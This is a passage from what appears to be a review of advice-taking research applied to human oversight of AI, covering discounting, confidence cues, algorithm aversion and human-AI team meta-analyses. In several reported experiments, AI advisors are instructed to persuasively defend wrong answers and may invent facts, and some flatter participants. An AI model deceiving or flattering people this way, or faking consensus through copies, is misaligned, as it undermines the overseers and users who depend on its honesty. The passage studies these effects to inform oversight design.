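Few people move 39% of the way toward the advice each time. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, compare Soll and Larrick's experiments with three other studies. Participants rejected the advice completely in 25% to 60% of cases and adopted it completely in 2% to 13%. In Soll and Larrick's experiments, they settled near the midpoint in 17% to 25% of cases.

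Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe responding to advice as a two-stage decision. People first decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move. Statisticians call this a hurdle model. The largest test of it so far is a 2026 meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, which covers more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common choice overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But results varied widely between studies, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

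People who reject advice outright or adopt it outright lose the chance for their own error and the adviser's to partly cancel. Since people reject advice far more often than they adopt it outright, a trainer who wants to improve people's judgment should first look at when they reject advice.

### The advisor's confidence

Refusing some advice outright can still be a good policy if people refuse the right advice, and they could use the advisor's confidence to decide which advice to refuse. According to *Context of advice*, Soll and Larrick found that people gave more weight to advice when the advisor expressed more confidence in it. Psychologists call the underlying assumption that more confident advice is more accurate the confidence heuristic. It gives overconfident advisors more influence than their accuracy deserves. The chapter's example is a colleague who answers every question quickly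 and confidently. A listener who takes this as a sign that the colleague is sure of a particular answer will rely on that answer too much.

Listeners who learn an advisor's record should be able to allow for its overconfidence. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested how well people do this. Their 89 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, judged its direction and stated how likely they were to be within 10 degrees of the truth. Before making a final judgment, they saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisors. One advisor was about as accurate as the participant but 20% more confident on average, and another was 20% less confident. Two others matched the participant's average accuracy and confidence, but one was reliably more confident when it was right, while the other's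 confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right.

Participants saw the correct answer after each of 54 trials with an adviser, so they had many chances to notice overconfidence. In a second experiment they also read a description of the adviser's characteristics and their own. They adapted to the different advisers, which generally made them more accurate. But they fell well short of what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved with the same information, especially with the better advisers. They gave too much weight to their own judgments and confidence, and often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser in general to the case in front of them. Both errors persisted after participants had read the descriptions, so warning people that an adviser is overconfident may not be enough to make them correct for it case by case.

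### Distance from one's own view

People also judge advice by how far it is from what they already think. In a second study, Yaniv had 48 students estimate historical dates, then gave them advice chosen to be near, moderately far from or very far from their own answers. The table shows how much weight they gave the advice at each distance.

| Participants | Near advice | Intermediate | Far advice |
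|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

When two estimates are far apart, at least one must be badly wrong, but the distance alone doesn't show which. The more knowledgeable students had some reason to suspect the advisor's estimate, while the less knowledgeable ones had more reason to suspect their own. By giving far advice about half the weight, the less knowledgeable students cut their errors by 27%, compared with 6% for the other group. An overseer who is less accurate than their advisor and discounts distant advice would reject it in many of the cases where their own answer is furthest off.

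In a third study, Yaniv created the advice by shifting each student's estimate by a fixed number of years, half the time toward the truth and half the time away from it. Averaged over the three shift sizes, the more knowledgeable half of the students gave helpful advice a weight of 0.31 and unhelpful advice 0.23, while the less knowledgeable half gave them 0.37 and 0.32. So the students had a slight ability to tell good advice from bad, even with only a number and their own memory to go on.

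Yaniv's three categories of distance were too broad to show how people respond to very close advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports an experiment in which 27 students estimated distances between European capitals and received advice between 5% and 75% away from their own answers. They ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time. The weight they gave advice rose steeply as the distance grew and then declined slowly. Near advice still made them more confident in the answers they kept, but this effect disappeared once the advice was more than about 35% to 40% away. Treating a near match as confirmation is reasonable if the two people reached their answers independently, but if they relied on the same mistaken source, it makes the person more certain of an error.

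*Context of advice*, however, describes experiments by Hütter and Ache in which people gave more weight to advice the further it was from their own estimate. The effect of distance therefore seems to depend on the task, so overseers may not always dismiss the advice that surprises them most.

### Track record, and agreement as a substitute

People who learn the correct answers can judge an advisor by results. *Context of advice* reports that participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments on historical dates gave more weight to better advisors, especially when they received feedback, but also without it. Being told about an advisor's expertise can have a stronger effect than seeing how the advisor performs. When Önkal and colleagues varied the expertise of advisors on stock prices, telling participants about it had a substantial effect, while letting them see the advisor's performance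 had a clear effect only in follow-up experiments.

It may seem odd that people can recognize a better advisor without ever seeing a correct answer. They can do it because accurate people tend to agree with each other. On yes-or-no questions, if a participant is right with probability p, an advisor is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

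The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. A participant who is right 71% of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time on 63% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. Agreement is therefore a weak signal of an advisor's accuracy, because a 20-point gap in accuracy produces a gap of only about 8 points in agreement. If the participant is guessing, p is 0.5 and every advisor agrees with them half the time. This makes agreement least useful on tasks that are too hard for people to judge, where overseers most need help.

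Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested how much people rely on agreement when choosing an advisor. In nine experiments with 360 participants, people first worked with two computer-generated advisors in turn, then chose which one to consult on each new question. Some judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and others answered questions about when historical events happened. Without feedback, participants could tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones to some extent, but they also preferred advisors who often agreed with them. When one advisor was more accurate and the other agreed with them more often, participants who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while those who received none varied widely in their preferences.

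Jaquiery and Yeung point out that agreement misleads people when an advisor shares their biases or tailors its advice to what they already believe. People then come to trust the advisor because it repeats their mistakes. Oversight often resembles the condition without feedback, since nobody would need an overseer if the correct answers were readily available. An organization can partly make up for the missing feedback by mixing questions with known answers in with the real ones and telling overseers the results.

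### Why people favor their own opinion

Yaniv attributes egocentric discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own estimates but not for the advisor's. For example, someone who remembers two facts about the Suez Canal and sees only "1830" from a stranger has more evidence for their own answer. This explanation fits his finding that knowledgeable people discount advice more, since they have more reasons to recall. It also fits an experiment by Schultze and colleagues, described in *Context of advice*, in which people discounted advice less after thinking of reasons it might be right.

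Other researchers think people discount advice because they overrate their own judgment. In three studies reported in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018), people discounted advice less when a harder task reduced their confidence in their own answers, and when the advice came from an expert whom they trusted more. Gino and Moore had earlier asked people to guess strangers' body weights from photographs. Participants gave advice a weight of about 0.4 when the photographs were clear and slightly more than 0.5 when they were blurred. *Naïve realism and capturing the “wisdom of dyads”* links discounting to the belief that one is more objective than other people. Its participants discounted a partner's estimates less if they had first rated their own and their partner's objectivity.

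Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared these two explanations and found that neither was adequate. They gave people identical feedback on the accuracy of past judgments in two situations. People averaged the estimates when combining those of others, so they seem able to use averaging, but they often ignored advice when revising their own estimate after seeing someone else's. Overrating their own ability didn't fully explain this, because they gave advice too little weight even given their own view of who was the better judge.

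Anchoring, in which people start from the first number they consider (here, their own estimate) and adjust too little, doesn't seem to explain why people stay close to their own estimates. Harvey and Harries swapped the labels, so that participants saw the advice marked as their own earlier estimate and their earlier estimate marked as advice. Anchoring would have kept participants close to the number they had actually produced, but they stayed close to the one labeled as theirs. Trouche and colleagues found the same when they secretly switched the two. This result is also a problem for Yaniv's explanation, because changing a label doesn't change which number a person originally had reasons for.

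People seem to favor an opinion, then, because they think of it as their own. Hiding the question can prevent them from forming one. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel showed some students six estimates of the calories in "food D" without naming the food. These students were less confident in their answers than students who knew the food and had made their own estimate, but they were off by 66.0 calories on average, compared with 76.2. In a second study, students who knew the food didn't have to record a first estimate, but their mean error was still 76.0, apparently because they had formed an opinion anyway. Overseers who have read a case may do the same, so no longer asking them to write down a first judgment won't necessarily stop them from favoring it, and hiding the case from them would defeat the purpose of oversight.

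Trouche and colleagues suggest that people might discount advice because advisors sometimes have interests of their own, and someone who always gives advice less than full weight is harder to exploit. In an experiment by Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, participants gave less weight to advisors with a conflict of interest, unless the experimenters had first made the participants anxious. *Context of advice* extends the argument to honest advisors, who may misunderstand the question or put less effort into it than the person who has to live with the answer. On this view, discounting is a sensible default that people bring into laboratories where it is a mistake. Computer simulations suggest that this default could have evolved.

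This account is compatible with the others because it explains why the habit exists, not how it works in the moment. It is also hard to test, since a general default predicts discounting almost everywhere. Zonca and colleagues deliberately said nothing about their artificial advisers' intentions and still found egocentric bias, which shows that people don't need a specific reason for suspicion to discount advice. If the default is this general, it will apply to trustworthy and deceptive advisers alike, which makes it a poor defense for an overseer who could find out which kind they are dealing with.

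### From student estimates to oversight

Most of these participants were students with little to gain or lose, who answered in private. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a setting with much more at stake, the Norwegian television show *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"). Its contestants estimate things like how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and try to get closer to the truth than the average answer of viewers playing along in an app. Three times per episode, they can turn for advice to friends and family, celebrities in the studio, or the average answer from their hometown. In the final round, the typical sum at stake was about a month's salary.

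The 49 contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58, with no sign of egocentric discounting. They adopted it completely 22% of the time and rejected it completely only 12%. Following it made almost no difference to their accuracy. Their average error was 22% of the response scale, the same as if they had always kept their own estimate or always adopted the advice. Averaging the two would have reduced it only to 21%. The contestant's and advisor's estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth in just 30 of 147 cases, so their errors rarely canceled out.

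High stakes may have led contestants to give advice more weight, but they also asked for the advice, heard the reasons behind much of it, and would have had to reject it in front of a large audience. The questions were also unusually hard. Contestants saved their advice for the rounds with the most money, but in the final round the weight they gave it was unrelated to the amount at stake. The show therefore doesn't establish what reduces discounting. But contestants gave advice more than twice the weight that Yaniv's students did, so an average from student experiments is a poor guide to what people will do elsewhere.

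The benchmark of one half doesn't apply to oversight either, because an overseer and an AI system don't come from the same population. If the AI's typical error is half the overseer's, even an overseer who gave its advice a weight of 48%, as people do with advisors described as high in quality, would be less accurate than the AI alone.

The cues people use to judge advice seem more likely to carry over to AI oversight than the amount of weight they give it. Like the participants in these studies, overseers see confident statements, descriptions of how good the adviser is, and answers that match or contradict their own, often without learning who was right. But the student experiments leave out many of the ways an overseer can check advice. Yaniv's participants saw only a number and could test it only against their memory, whereas a rater with an AI fact-checker can read its reasoning and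 open the sources it cites. Experiments with bare estimates may therefore understate how well people can tell good advice from bad when they have evidence to examine.

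## Laboratory studies of advice from AI systems

Studies of advice from algorithms have produced two results that seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the human alternative. They called this *algorithm aversion*. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, an effect known as *algorithm appreciation*. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), which summarizes a talk on Logg's experiments, this effect held for estimates about an image, forecasts of songs' popularity and even predictions of romantic attraction, where researchers had expected aversion.

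Much of the conflict between these findings comes from what the experimenters showed people and asked them to compare. Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that people expect too much of algorithms at first and then doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. Logg's participants mostly compared an algorithm with another person. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, as egocentric discounting, the tendency to favor one's own opinion over advice, would predict.

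People's response to algorithmic advice also depends on the task. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) cites later studies in which people responded differently to algorithms on objective and subjective questions, and resisted medical AI because they thought it would overlook what was unique about them. The description of the human advisor can also affect the result. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites evidence that the way experimenters present the human and the algorithm changes how competent each seems. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave advice from a personal AI a weight of 0.41 and advice from a human expert a weight of 0.44, both close to the average for advice from people.

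Aversion and appreciation both describe how much advice people accept overall. An overseer who gives up on an assistant after one visible mistake discounts all its advice, and one who favors it because of its label gives all of it extra weight. Neither habit helps the overseer tell when the assistant is wrong.

### Conversations with an advisor that is always wrong

In most of these experiments the advice was a number or a label. A chatbot can also argue, answer objections and flatter, and people use the same one repeatedly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable such an advisor is. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a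 scale model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for, told it to be as persuasive as possible, and allowed it to make things up. During the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the advisor argued against the participant's original answer. The main results come from that fifth conversation, in which an advisor labeled "helpful" for its earlier record could be arguing for a wrong answer.

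The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 psychology students, used a fifth question on which the student had little confidence. In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the helpful advisor persuaded 95% of them, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. In the second experiment, students never learned the correct answers, and the unhelpful advisor's four wrong answers in a row made no difference. It persuaded 89% of students, compared with 90% for the helpful advisor and 88% for the mixed one.

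The third experiment was a harder test of persuasion. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the fifth question, they used the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had no conversation and saw only a hint, a single message that stated an answer without reasons. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer.

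| | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The results show that students without feedback did not become warier of an advisor that had been wrong every time. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad advisor.

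Feedback had a large effect, but students learned from it how far to trust the advisor in general. This protected students from bad advice if they had seen the advisor fail. Students who had seen it succeed four times gave up a correct answer two-thirds of the time, compared with 38% for students who had the same advisor but no feedback. An overseer who knows only a source's record is poorly equipped to notice when a reliable source makes a mistake.

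The result without feedback is more discouraging than those of two earlier studies that Jones and colleagues cite, by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung, in which people could adjust to an advisor's accuracy without learning the correct answers. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people did this by trusting advisors who confidently agreed with them. The results may differ partly because Jones and colleagues removed that clue. They chose questions so that each student had been right on half of the first four, and had the advisor agree with the student on half of them. Every advisor therefore agreed with the student equally often, whatever its accuracy. For overseers who are right more often than not, agreement would be a slightly better clue to an advisor's accuracy.

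Trust also started high, and it mostly fell as people saw errors rather than growing as they saw successes. Their behavior changed more slowly than their opinions. Students in the first experiment rated the unhelpful advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still took its final answer. They also found it about as believable that the advisor had made honest errors as that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

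### AI advisors and human advisors

The fourth experiment had 386 participants, recruited online. Some played the advisor, under the same instructions as the AI, which was now GPT-5. Everyone receiving advice got feedback. Recipients ended up with the advisor's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of those with a human, including conversations in which the advisor supported what they already believed. When the advisor and recipient disagreed in the first conversation, the AI persuaded the recipient 83% of the time and the human advisor did so 50% of the time. In the final conversation, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people and one with a mixed record persuaded 55%. Human advisors with perfect and mixed records persuaded 51% and 45%, which are too close to distinguish.

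This result differs from Logg's, although both show people favoring machines. Logg and colleagues compared responses to advice that people believed came from an algorithm or a person. Jones and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of advisor they had, and the advice itself differed. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors'. When defending a correct answer, the AI made false statements in about 5% of conversations, while the human advisors did so in 35%, claiming, for example, that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Most people advised by the AI recognized it as one, and about half of those advised by a human also thought they were talking to an AI, but this belief made little difference to whether they were persuaded. The AI was probably more persuasive because it argued better. The human advisors were also ordinary participants defending randomly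 assigned answers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the AI would compare with a specialist.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

In the final conversations of their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues did not find that talking with the AI helped people tell good advice from bad. It might have helped, even when the AI's record didn't, if correct answers are easier to defend. The researchers also pooled 677 first and final conversations, from all four experiments, in which the AI disagreed with the participant. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. This is a discrimination (d′) of about 0.3, well below the level at which an overseer could add much to a more accurate AI.

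The researchers estimated that the advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. As their confidence rose, people who were right became much harder to persuade, while people who were wrong became only slightly harder to persuade. Knowing something about the question seems to help people test the argument. In the third experiment, correct hints worked no better than incorrect ones (25% against 32%) among participants who got no feedback, which suggests that people need an argument to test.

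Confidence doesn't reliably protect people, though, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Self-rated expertise in the subject didn't predict resistance to persuasion, but a liking for effortful thinking modestly did. Conversations in which the AI flattered the participant were more likely to end in agreement, although this is only a correlation.

In the fourth experiment, human advisors persuaded listeners 65% of the time when arguing for true answers and 33% of the time when arguing for false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The gap was 32 percentage points for humans and 15 for the AI, but the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant. If it is real, the AI's skill at arguing makes its advice harder to check, because it can defend a false answer nearly as well as a true one.

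### Short sessions and instructed advisors

These alarming persuasion rates would do much less damage if the advisor were usually right. If the raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task had accepted correct advice 81% of the time and incorrect advice 71% of the time, and their errors were independent of the fact-checker's, they would have been right on about 86% of sentences. That is 11 points better than they did alone and slightly worse than the fact-checker. Jones and colleagues made the advisor wrong far more often than a good assistant would be. This is the right way to measure vulnerability, but it makes their results a poor guide to overall accuracy.

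The advisor was also instructed to defend wrong answers, much as in the consultancy experiments that debate researchers run. GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when asked to, so it had the relevant knowledge even when it defended false answers. An honestly mistaken assistant might be less polished, or it might be more convincing because nothing in its training or instructions pulls it toward the correct answer. In 8% of the conversations in which an AI was told to defend a false answer, it conceded the point, which gave participants a clue that they wouldn't necessarily get from a sincere mistake.

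Five short conversations in one sitting are also a poor substitute for months of daily use. People who use an assistant for longer may learn which topics it handles badly, or may stop checking it. Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for accuracy, so some may not have tried hard, though payment may not solve that. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in three studies that AI advice, which was usually incorrect, led people to answer questions they would otherwise have left unanswered. Small payments for accuracy did not measurably reduce this effect.

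All these questions had a known correct answer, so the researchers could give feedback and count errors. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also ask chatbots about ethical and personal choices, which have no agreed answer. Persuasion may work differently for those choices. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants deciding how much to donate preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. People give up less when they switch answers on a physics puzzle than when they change a decision about their own money.

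### Showing the advisor's confidence

Since people seldom get immediate feedback, designers have tried to help them by changing what the advisor shows. Such changes improved people's ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice in seven of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six. Part of the problem is that a new display can make people accept more advice, both right and wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants followed 67.8% of correct advice and 56.2% of incorrect advice with one display, and 77.4% and 64.6% with another.

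A confidence score should do better, because it can vary from case to case. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. In their study, 192 people each judged eight difficult medical questions after seeing an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, a second saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

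| Display | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% |
| One percentage | 77% | 55% |
| Percentage for each step | 82% | 52% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% |

Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement overall, while the single percentage and the diagram had no measurable effect on it. The diagram discouraged checking. People who saw it clicked a link in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they may have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. The study measured agreement with the AI's answers, since nobody gave an answer before seeing the AI's. The agreement rates still show that people who could search the web had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but no display measurably improved that ability.

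The percentages themselves may have been poor signals. The researchers got the single score by asking the model how uncertain it was, and models are often confident when they are wrong. Even calibrated confidence isn't always a useful signal. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on some sets of questions, an AI's confidence in its correct answers overlapped heavily with its confidence in its incorrect ones.

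People can use an AI's confidence score if it is informative and they have a chance to learn what it means. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer and its confidence on 50 trials, and asked whether the AI was right. The question was which color of moving dots was more numerous, but the numbers were equal, so participants could rely only on the confidence score. The AI was right half the time, and an ideal observer using its scores could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. After each trial, participants saw whether their judgment had been correct.

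With a standard AI, participants initially accepted 72% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. By the last ten trials they accepted 90% and 18%, which raised d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, from about 0.6 to 2.2. Participants did about as well when the AI was consistently overconfident or underconfident, so they had learned to correct for the bias in its confidence scores. They struggled when the AI was more often right at low confidence, and after 30 trials 44% of them were still doing little better than guessing.

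This is the clearest improvement in discrimination among these studies, but the setting was unusually favorable. Participants had no opinion of their own to defend, the signal was strong, and feedback was immediate. Designers might shorten the learning by adjusting the confidence score people see. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusted a calibrated model's displayed confidence to allow for the way people distort probabilities, and reports that people made better decisions. Getting people to use confidence scores well is also a problem when they check facts with an AI's help.

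Answers can also express doubt in words. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which beginning answers with "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" worked less well. Discounting hedged answers helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones if the model hedges mainly when it is wrong. If it hedges every answer, readers can only trust it less overall.

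### An advisor that sometimes gives no advice

A system can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low, which researchers call abstention. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do get. They gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and several bad ones. Roughly half the people got AI advice on every decision. The rest got none on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers had told this second group that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but they chose the two decisions at random. They then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups got advice.

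Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, letting the AI sometimes abstain raised acceptance of its advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance went from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. When their first answer was bad, those who always got advice became less likely to accept it as the session went on, while those whose AI sometimes abstained did not. Self-rated experts in the abstention group also reported less mental effort, which Wolczynski and colleagues offer as the explanation. But they estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point rise, so most of it remains unexplained.

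The experiment can't show whether abstention improves discrimination, because the AI never recommended a bad option. The experts' extra acceptance may have been useful, since it was greatest when their first answer was wrong. Because the AI abstained at random, the experiment also leaves out the main reason for abstaining, which is to withhold the least certain answers. A real system that did this would remove many errors before the overseer saw them, and so do some of the selective discounting itself. As with confidence-based routing, this helps only if people handle the withheld cases better than the AI would have.

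### Several AI advisors at once

An overseer who doubts one AI can ask others. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI systems on 50 yes-or-no predictions. Each group predicted either whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations for its predictions. Without advice, participants were right about 64% of the time.

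Three advisors led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisors and 70.6% with one. Five advisors gave no significant improvement over one on any task. Larger gains were possible in principle. If the advisors' errors were independent, a simple majority vote would be right in 78% of cases with three advisors and 84% with five. But these models were trained on the same 500 examples, so their errors surely overlapped, and the real majorities would have been less accurate.

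Participants responded strongly to whether the panel agreed. For the three-advisor groups, the table shows how often participants who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Task | Unanimous panel: right / wrong advice taken | Split panel: right / wrong advice taken |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 79% | 46% / 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 58% | 31% / 25% |
| Dating | 59% / 68% | 37% / 35% |

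A unanimous panel roughly doubled acceptance of both right and wrong advice. At a given level of agreement, participants showed little or no ability to tell which advice was wrong. But agreement is itself a useful signal, because the systems were more accurate when they all agreed. Someone who follows unanimous panels and hesitates over split ones is discounting advice selectively, even without understanding the case. This worked less well with five advisors. When the advisors split three to two, participants lost confidence and did not become measurably more accurate.

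Giving the AI advisors human faces, names and a conversational tone had no measurable effect on accuracy or reliance. The larger danger is that agreement among advisors may mislead the overseer. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone can create an artificial majority by copying AI systems in large numbers. Even without bad intent, five assistants built on similar models can all make the same mistake, and the overseer would see unanimous advice.

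## Pooled comparisons: how often the pair beats both members

On average across many experiments, people do better with an AI's help than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two working alone. Researchers pool experiments because the design of each one affects whether a person with AI help beats the AI. For example, Jones and colleagues instructed an AI to defend wrong answers, while Tsuchiya and Baba picked cases on which each AI was right exactly 70% of the time.

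### The 2020–2023 baseline

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Every experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Many tested several conditions, which produced 370 comparisons. The paper put accuracy, error and quality on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

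People working with an AI outscored people working alone by 0.64 on this scale, a medium to large gain. But they scored 0.23 below whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options (−0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the pair scored 0.19 above the better member. That gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is too large for chance to explain easily. Judging whether an AI's answer is correct is a decision task, so −0.27 is the relevant figure for most oversight.

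Pairs lost on average, but the results varied enormously, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Campagner and colleagues report how often pairs beat both members, which an average doesn't show. In three of their seven clinical datasets, clinicians with AI help beat both the AI and their own unaided judgments. Unaided clinicians were more accurate than the AI in those three datasets and less accurate in the other four.

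### Why pairs do better when the AI is weaker

The larger meta-analysis shows the same reversal. When people alone outperformed the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the pair scored 0.54 below the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

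Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but people's reluctance to change their minds could produce much of the reversal by itself. Suppose that when people and an AI disagree, people accept 34% of its correct answers and 20% of its incorrect ones, the averages from ten datasets described below. With a weaker AI, the pair beats both members as long as the cases where only the person is right outnumber the cases where only the AI is right by less than 1.7 to 1 (34 divided by 20). With a stronger AI, the pair beats both only if the cases where only the AI is right outnumber the cases where only the person is right by less than about 1.2 to 1 (80 divided by 66, the percentages of incorrect and correct answers that people reject). People are equally able to tell good advice from bad in both situations,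 but sticking to their own answers does less harm when those answers are usually the better ones.

Campagner and colleagues' endoscopy data contain an example. Clinicians who rated videos of ulcerative colitis took 34% of correct advice and 22% of incorrect advice. They discriminated less well than the small-bowel clinicians described earlier, who took 34% and 15%. Yet the colitis raters beat both parties, with 84.2% accuracy compared with 82.6% alone and 80.0% for the AI, while the small-bowel raters fell just short of a stronger AI. (Slightly more than half of the colitis raters' gain came from changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed, but they would have beaten both without it.)

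If reluctance explains much of the reversal, reviewers who improve on an early system may do worse than the AI alone once a better system replaces it.

### Limits of the baseline, and a newer synthesis

In more than 95% of the arrangements in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs scored 0.22 above the better party, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The meta-analysis also excluded tasks that a person and an AI can do only together, because it required scores for each party alone.

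Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, so the pooled figures can't show whether doctors would catch an AI's few catastrophic errors. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly lower average if they did. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favored studies in which pairs beat both parties. They did find signs that journals had favored studies in which pairs beat people alone, so the gain of 0.64 over people alone may be too high.

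The meta-analysis is also limited because most of the AI systems it covers are older than today's generative models. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on overseeing advanced AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023. On that evidence alone, the loss might have been shrinking.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and keep up to date by finding papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies appeared in the earlier meta-analysis. By October 2026 it contained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced this gap to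 0.20.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, or about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. The rest can show whether AI improved people's performance, but not whether the pair outperformed the AI alone. Reading papers automatically could also introduce errors. A second AI from another developer rechecked samples of 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but the researchers consider their own equally small checks a sanity test rather than proof of reliability. Because they accepted only peer-reviewed papers, most of the models tested were probably well behind those now in use.

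In the newer studies, pairs that divided the work did better against both standards. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Medicine is not a clear exception to the general result. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using language models did not consistently outperform the models alone, and described the evidence as preliminary.

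### What happens when person and AI disagree

A loss of 0.23 or 0.35 standard deviations is hard to translate into errors and doesn't show what people did wrong. Berger and colleagues address both problems by reanalyzing ten datasets containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. Dermatologists looked for skin cancer and endoscopists for colon lesions. Other participants judged hotel, beer and book reviews, news headlines and possible deepfake videos, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested.

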